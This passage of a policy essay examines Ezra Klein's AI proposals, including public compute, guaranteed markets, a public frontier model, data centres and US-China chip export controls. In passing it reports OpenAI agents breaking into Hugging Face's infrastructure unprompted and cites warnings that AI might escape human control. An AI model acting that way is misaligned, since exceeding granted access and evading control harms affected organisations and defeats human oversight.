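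Klein wants the government to buy compute and make it affordable for universities and public agencies, even if the government has no model of its own. He wrote that demand already exceeds supply, and that Goldman Sachs can afford huge amounts while public universities can't. Before he joined the Trump White House, Dean Ball made a similar case in Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*. Meta alone expected to have 350,000 advanced chips by the end of 2024, and the leading companies were far ahead of academic researchers. A government could buy computing time in bulk and award it to research teams, much as observatories award time on large telescopes.

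Klein expects most AI capacity to stay in private hands, so he also wants to give companies a reason to work on public problems. His precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Under it, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Klein would have the government name a result it wants, such as a drug, and guarantee a market for it, provided people get fair access.

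This could matter most for rare diseases, which have too few patients to attract much investment. Suppose a treatment costs $400 million to develop, has a one in four chance of working, and would earn $800 million if it did. The expected revenue is only $200 million, so no company tries. If the government promises to pay $2 billion for the treatment if it works and nothing if it fails, the expected revenue rises to $500 million and the project becomes worthwhile.

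Klein asked Clark whether $10 billion or $15 billion in prizes for solving about 15 public problems would change what Anthropic worked on, and Clark said he didn't think so. He explained that employees' time is the scarcest thing at an AI company, and that they need to know an agency will use their work. He wanted AI to help medical advice lines sort calls, so that patients would wait less and nurses could use their time better. He also praised the Energy Department's Genesis project, in which government scientists work with AI companies to speed up research, and said the country needed ten like it.

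Clark has a commercial interest in more government customers, but his objection is serious against a simple cash prize. It is weaker against Warp Speed, which also helped companies with trials, manufacturing and distribution. A guaranteed market for a drug would mainly attract drug companies, which could buy AI from Anthropic or anyone else.

Klein's fourth proposal concerns government services. Trump ended Direct File, the free online tax filing service of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Klein imagines something that goes much further, an AI system that uses the agency's own income data to work through people's taxes with them. It could then become a "digital concierge" that tells people about everything the government offers that might help them. He told Hayes that the tax assistant would now be "trivial" for the IRS to have. That may be true of the software, but the word fits poorly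 with *Abundance*, which Klein co-wrote. He also said that agencies would need to make their data work together and that current privacy rules prevent this. He has compared AI to electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned them around it.

Finally, Klein wants public money for data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of known structures that the National Science Foundation began funding in the 1970s. Companies probably wouldn't have paid for decades of such work before anyone knew what AI could do with it. Klein wants the government to clean up its existing records, which Alberta's provincial government found much faster with AI, and to pay for new data sets on scientific problems that AI can't yet solve. The economist Tyler Cowen approvingly quoted Klein's passages on data and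 guaranteed markets in Marginal Revolution's *The returns to good data are rising* (2026), adding that "negativism" would not win on AI.

### Could a government run a frontier model?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could build its own AI model. *The government has no business in AI* argues that a federal model would be "obsolete before it was finished", and that the government would have to compete for scarce chips and engineers with some of the richest companies in history. The institute cites the disastrous launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, and the billions of dollars the IRS recently needed to update its systems. It also expects politicians to fight over where to put the data centres and to add many requirements to the project, as they did with the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American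 chip factories.

Klein answered the point about cost in 2023, when he said in *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI and what DC could do* that AI research was expensive for most companies but affordable for a country. He thought finding the right engineers would be harder but "doable". The leading companies now spend far more than they did then, but a programme costing $20 billion a year, for example, would still take up only about 0.3 percent of the roughly $7 trillion federal budget.

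A public frontier model would be harder to keep current than to fund, because it would fall behind within months unless the government kept replacing it. Klein argued to Hayes that AI companies may have little lasting advantage over newcomers. Elon Musk's Grok started late and still got within a few months of the leading models, and developers can "distil" a strong model by training a new one on its answers. If Klein is right, staying close to the frontier costs much less than leading it. But Grok only shows that a private company can catch up, and Tahanan's developers moved quickly partly because they avoided public money.

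The institute's view of the CHIPS Act is much like that of Klein, who has criticised the Biden administration for adding goals such as childcare to its chip subsidies. But the institute concludes that the government should stay out, while Klein wants to remove the obstacles so that the government can do the job. A public frontier model would be a poor first project for his reforms, since it would need many of them to have succeeded already.

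The rest of his agenda is easier to defend. An agency can buy computing time without training a model. The institute itself concedes that government is "pretty good at collecting and distributing data", which helps Klein's case for public data sets. But the IRS's old computer systems are a good reason to expect the tax assistant to take longer than he suggests.

### Who would control it?

"Direct public control" could in practice mean control by the president. Klein published the May column just over three months after the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for limiting military use of Claude, so he knew what a government might want from a model with no such limits. Nelson has seen a similar danger in civilian agencies. *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Tech Policy Press, March 2025) describes DOGE as gutting agencies with the stated aim of using AI to take over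 key functions and find supposed fraud.

The digital concierge has the same problem. A system that joins a family's tax, health and benefit records could find them help they didn't know about, but it could also help an official find people to investigate or cut off from benefits. The concierge needs much the same detailed picture of a person's life that worried Klein in the Pentagon dispute. The law could let the system open someone's records only when that person asks, and bar other agencies from seeing the results. Klein has called for clear laws on government use of AI, but his May column doesn't propose safeguards like these.

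A public model might be safer under an independent board. Hayes, discussing who should decide whether a company may release a model, pointed to central banks and nuclear regulators as bodies that combine technical expertise with some democratic accountability. The same design could make a public model more independent of the White House. It would also make the model harder for voters to influence, and voter influence was part of the reason for having a public model.

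Critics on the left worry more about companies. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who campaigns against monopolies, wrote in her review of *Abundance* that she couldn't tell whether the book called for modest zoning reform or sweeping deregulation, or whether its programme had room for anti-monopoly politics. AI makes the question of monopoly more pressing because a handful of companies now control the chips, cloud services, models and apps (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy should have the keys*). If the government buys compute for universities, much of the money will go to those companies.

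Public data can enrich companies too. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor (2024) finds it a mystery that governments hand over years of publicly funded research without giving the public a say in how companies use it. AlphaFold, Klein's best example, may be a case of this. Social Europe's *Outsourcing Our Future to For-Profit AI* argues that the 2024 Nobel Prize for its Google researchers helped to legitimise the privatisation of science, though it acknowledges that Google released the AlphaFold2 model and its code. Klein asks for fair distribution when the government guarantees a market, but he sets no similar condition for companies that profit from public data sets.

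Klein also addresses corporate power. He told Hayes that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent over $115 million on the 2026 midterms to support a radically deregulatory agenda. But he thought the AI industry was broadly competitive at the time, and he resisted Hayes's suggestion that the need for huge numbers of chips made concentration inevitable. He said public options and easier entry for new companies could prevent it. Hayes replied that people won't believe in AI's benefits without a plausible account of who gets them, and Klein agreed that the companies would never supply one.

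In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute again warns against treating the industry's current course as inevitable. Klein's column assumes that AI "will be used". He told the conference that political decisions determine whether AI is good or bad, but his agenda consists almost entirely of things to build and would give a town or a workforce few ways to refuse AI.

### Data centres

Many towns are refusing anyway. David Wallace-Wells, in a Times column quoted in New Savanna's *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026), described Americans storming town halls to protest against data centres and coming to see the biggest AI companies as a new oligarchy. Klein wrote in May that data centres were "hideously unpopular" and that some places had banned them. The opposition crosses party lines: Hayes mentioned that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had just posted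 a poll showing overwhelming opposition to data centres.

This looks awkward for Klein, who has spent years criticising residents for blocking new homes. Another Times columnist, in *The left need sharper AI politics* (reprinted in The Nightly), saw "a strong dose of NIMBY environmentalism" ("not in my back yard") in the left's complaints that data centres use too much water and energy. Hayes sympathised with the protesters but half-suspected that they were using familiar tactics against a different target.

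Klein answered that data centres "are not like homes". He thinks the law should make homes easier to build because it is good for people to live in a community, but he doesn't want to make coal plants easier to build, because they harm the places around them. He put data centres in between, and agreed with towns that most of them would get only a bit of tax revenue from one.

Klein wants companies building data centres to pay for more than their own electricity, since he considers covering that the bare minimum. States could pass laws specifying in advance what a developer must invest in the grid, water supply and other local infrastructure. He called the data centre boom perhaps the biggest opportunity ever to modernise the energy grid with private money.

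Asking one project to serve so many purposes is close to what he criticised in the CHIPS Act. The important difference is certainty, because a developer can plan more easily for requirements it knows at the start than for demands it has to negotiate with each objector. A short list of requirements might therefore speed up construction, but every legislator will want to add something to it. A public frontier model would also need data centres, and the government would have to offer the towns around them the same kind of bargain.

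## How does Klein see the race with China and export controls?

American officials in both parties want the United States to build AGI before China does. In his March 2025 interview with Buchanan on The Ezra Klein Show, Klein called this the "controlling priority" of AI policy and said almost nobody disputed it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's restrictions on China partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. By that reasoning, delaying AGI to run safety tests gives China more time to get there first.

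Some invented scores show how two governments can end up rushing when both would prefer to be careful. Suppose each can test its AI systems thoroughly or skip the tests. A government scores 100 for reaching AGI first, 0 for coming second and −100 if there is a catastrophic accident, which would hurt both countries. The chance of an accident is 5 percent if both test and 20 percent if either skips. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to come first, but a country that skips while its rival tests always wins. The average scores for one government are:

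| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests | 42.5 | −20 |
| Government skips tests | 60 | 20 |

Skipping scores higher whatever the rival does, so both skip and average 20, although both would have averaged 42.5 if they had tested.

Klein described much the same trap in *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), a December episode of the podcast The Last Invention. He often hears policymakers name three goals for AI: "Make it fast, make it safe, make it ours." He thinks the last one always wins, partly because officials have decided that American control also makes AI safe. They then have to move fast to keep it American, and drop anything that causes delay, even if it would reduce the danger.

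AI researchers call the difficulty of getting a system to pursue the goals people intend "the alignment problem". Klein said on the podcast that the problem "is first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations". He argued that companies and governments put beating their competitors ahead of worrying about the human race. He thought the heads of the leading labs cared quite deeply about safety but had persuaded themselves that being first was most important, which was what their investors and regulators needed them to believe.

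Since then, some people in the industry have asked to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who said no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. This is some evidence against Klein's account of corporate incentives. But Pachocki also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority, which suggests he didn't expect companies to manage it alone.

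### Slowing down with a rival

Klein was more open to a general slowdown in early 2023. The host of 80,000 Hours reminded him that in March he had seemed positive about slowing the most advanced research to give society time to notice and fix problems. By the time of that interview, Klein wanted the delay to come from standards and liability. He compared it to nuclear power, where a company can't cut every corner to build a plant faster.

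His answer did not address China. An American standard could cover a Chinese chatbot sold in the United States, but it wouldn't slow a laboratory in Beijing. Its effect on the race depends on the size of the American lead. If meeting the standard delays American labs by five months, an eight-month lead would shrink to three months, and a three-month lead would become a two-month deficit.

By December 2025 Klein did not think stopping progress on AI was possible, plausible "or even necessarily desirable". He was responding to people who want a halt, so this doesn't contradict his support for standards that take time to meet. But he had described the race as the main obstacle to safety without proposing a way out of it.

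### What would be lost if China led?

Klein asked Buchanan to describe a world in which China reached AGI first. Buchanan focused on intelligence analysis and cyber operations, which he called a narrow case. Better AI would help a state find flaws in software, break into a rival's networks and analyse the large amount of information it collected there. Buchanan did not want to live in a world where China had these abilities, for both attack and defence, and the United States did not. American agencies also collect far more satellite images than people can examine, and AI could pick out the important ones.

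Klein pointed out that AI could give governments more reason to spy. When analysts can't get through the data they already have, one more intercepted message is worth little, but if AI can read everything, each extra message is worth more. Buchanan thought that was basically true, and said it made legal limits on collection more important.

The cyber example has become more persuasive since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure without anyone telling them to, but it doesn't establish that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. He was answering an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warned both that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that AI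 might escape human control. Bauschard argues that if AI might escape, there is little reason to assume the United States would still control the AI that won it the race.

Klein compared building AGI to summoning an "almost interplanetary ally" that neither the United States nor China understands. He said both were rushing to use AI in military planning because it can make decisions faster than people. He found it dangerous that AI was maturing while the two countries were in a "Thucydides trap", a rivalry between an established power and a rising one that can lead to war.

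### The argument over chips

Buchanan replied that the chip controls were meant to help with this. They slow China more than the United States, and he wanted America to use the resulting lead for safety and coordination, possibly including with China. "Yeah, but you're not in power anymore," Klein said. The next administration can use that lead to get further ahead instead of being careful.

Klein then asked whether the controls had made China a fiercer competitor. He said he did not want to be naive about the Chinese Communist Party, which wants the next era to be Chinese, so perhaps nothing could be done. But he thought it "pretty damn antagonistic" to cut the other biggest country off from the chips needed for the central technology of the age.

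Buchanan disagreed, saying that refusing to sell a country the world's most advanced technology was not a declaration of war, or even of a cold war. As an academic he had studied the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, and he was sure the two countries misunderstood each other to some degree. Klein thought the Chinese correctly understood that American policy was to get there first, and Buchanan had not disputed that this was the policy. Buchanan conceded that they probably did see it that way, but said he had also flown to Geneva to talk to Chinese officials about AI safety. He said he did not regret the export controls "for a second".

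Klein made the stronger argument in this exchange. Talks can correct a misunderstanding, but they are less useful when the other side understands correctly and still objects. They could still help with accidents, which neither government wants.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had given Klein another reason to question the policy. In January 2025 it released R1, which seemed to compete with the best American models after training on much less compute. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer told the Senate people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Klein also raised with Buchanan an argument he had heard on the left, including from Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that DeepSeek had shown AI didn't need giant companies and huge amounts of compute.

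Buchanan said the White House had been watching DeepSeek since late 2023 and that the reaction to R1 was overblown. DeepSeek's real progress had come a month earlier with V3, the more efficient model on which R1 was built. The company's chief executive had said its biggest constraint was advanced chips, rather than money or talent, and it had apparently smuggled some of its chips. American companies were finding efficiencies too, so Buchanan wanted to "tighten the screws".

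His reasoning works for the size of the lead, but export controls can keep China behind without keeping it from any particular capability for long. Suppose an American lab has 100,000 chips, a Chinese lab has 20,000, and both learn a method that triples what each chip can do. The American lab still has five times as much effective compute. But if a dangerous hacking system takes as much compute as 50,000 of the original chips could provide, the Chinese lab, which could not build it before, now can, because its 20,000 chips do the work of 60,000.

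Klein also wanted Buchanan to answer the strongest version of the case made by Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. Buchanan had said that every advanced chip would sell anyway. Klein thought Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was right that losing China would shrink the company's market in the long run, though he told Buchanan, "I'm not saying we shouldn't do the export controls." Buchanan accepted that the market would shrink but thought the controls were worth the loss.

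That is as close as Klein came to a verdict on the controls. He questioned them at length but neither opposed them nor made his own case for them. When he told The Last Invention that he was "quite surprised" to see the Trump administration selling advanced chips to China, he was remarking on its inconsistency. He had thought that if it believed in anything, it believed in holding back China's AI.

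### The controls in late 2026

The government has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the proceeds, and in January officials began considering licences for such chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

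The government then closed a large gap that had let Chinese companies rent time abroad on Nvidia's best chips, which they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats this remote access as an export that needs a licence. Providers have until 17 February to get one or cut off their customers. The rule came four years after the first controls and in the week Trump was due in China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported divisions within the administration over chip sales. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between using the controls to bargain and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between.

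The government has struggled to enforce export controls, even though they were the one AI policy Buchanan was sure of in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about a million chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a chip-diversion case in Singapore. On 3 December senators questioned Huang about smuggling.

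Chinese models still trail the best American ones, but only by months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which topped a popular coding benchmark. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from Faster, Please!, put it at about the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or a little higher. Opus 4.8 had been the company's flagship until June.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* has evidence for both men's views. Moonshot had to suspend new paid subscriptions to K3 because it lacked chips, which supports Buchanan. But another Chinese model, LongCat, was trained on Chinese chips, and the controls have discouraged researchers in the two countries from working together on safety. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, also says in its *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that Beijing has reason to push harder to make its own chips. The controls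 seem to have given the US more time, but also to have given China a stronger reason to stop relying on American chips.

### Is it a race?

Chan thinks the word "race" oversimplifies what each country wants. The leading American companies are trying to build AGI, while China's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 focuses more on using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. A country can do that well with models a few months behind the best.

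In the earlier example, suppose both governments score second place at 60 instead of 0. If the rival tests, testing now averages 71 and skipping averages 60, so each government would test if it trusted the other to do so. Talks and inspections could provide that trust. But if only China scores second place at 60 and Washington still scores it at 0, the United States will skip testing whatever China does. China then does better by skipping too, averaging 44 instead of the 28 it would get by testing, so both rush even though only Washington sees second place as a disaster.

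Chan's objection has limits, because China also has ambitions at the frontier. Xi Jinping gave a speech in the summer of 2026 on making China the world's top AI provider, according to CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models*.

In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the common claim that China would keep going if America slowed down. Salib (2026) is less hopeful. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If chip controls served as that threat, they would become a bargaining tool, whereas Buchanan valued them mainly for protecting the American lead.

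Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) concede in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country is ready to slow down, but they think the two still have plenty to discuss. Trump and Xi were due to continue their AI talks in Shenzhen in November, the same week the new chip rule took effect.
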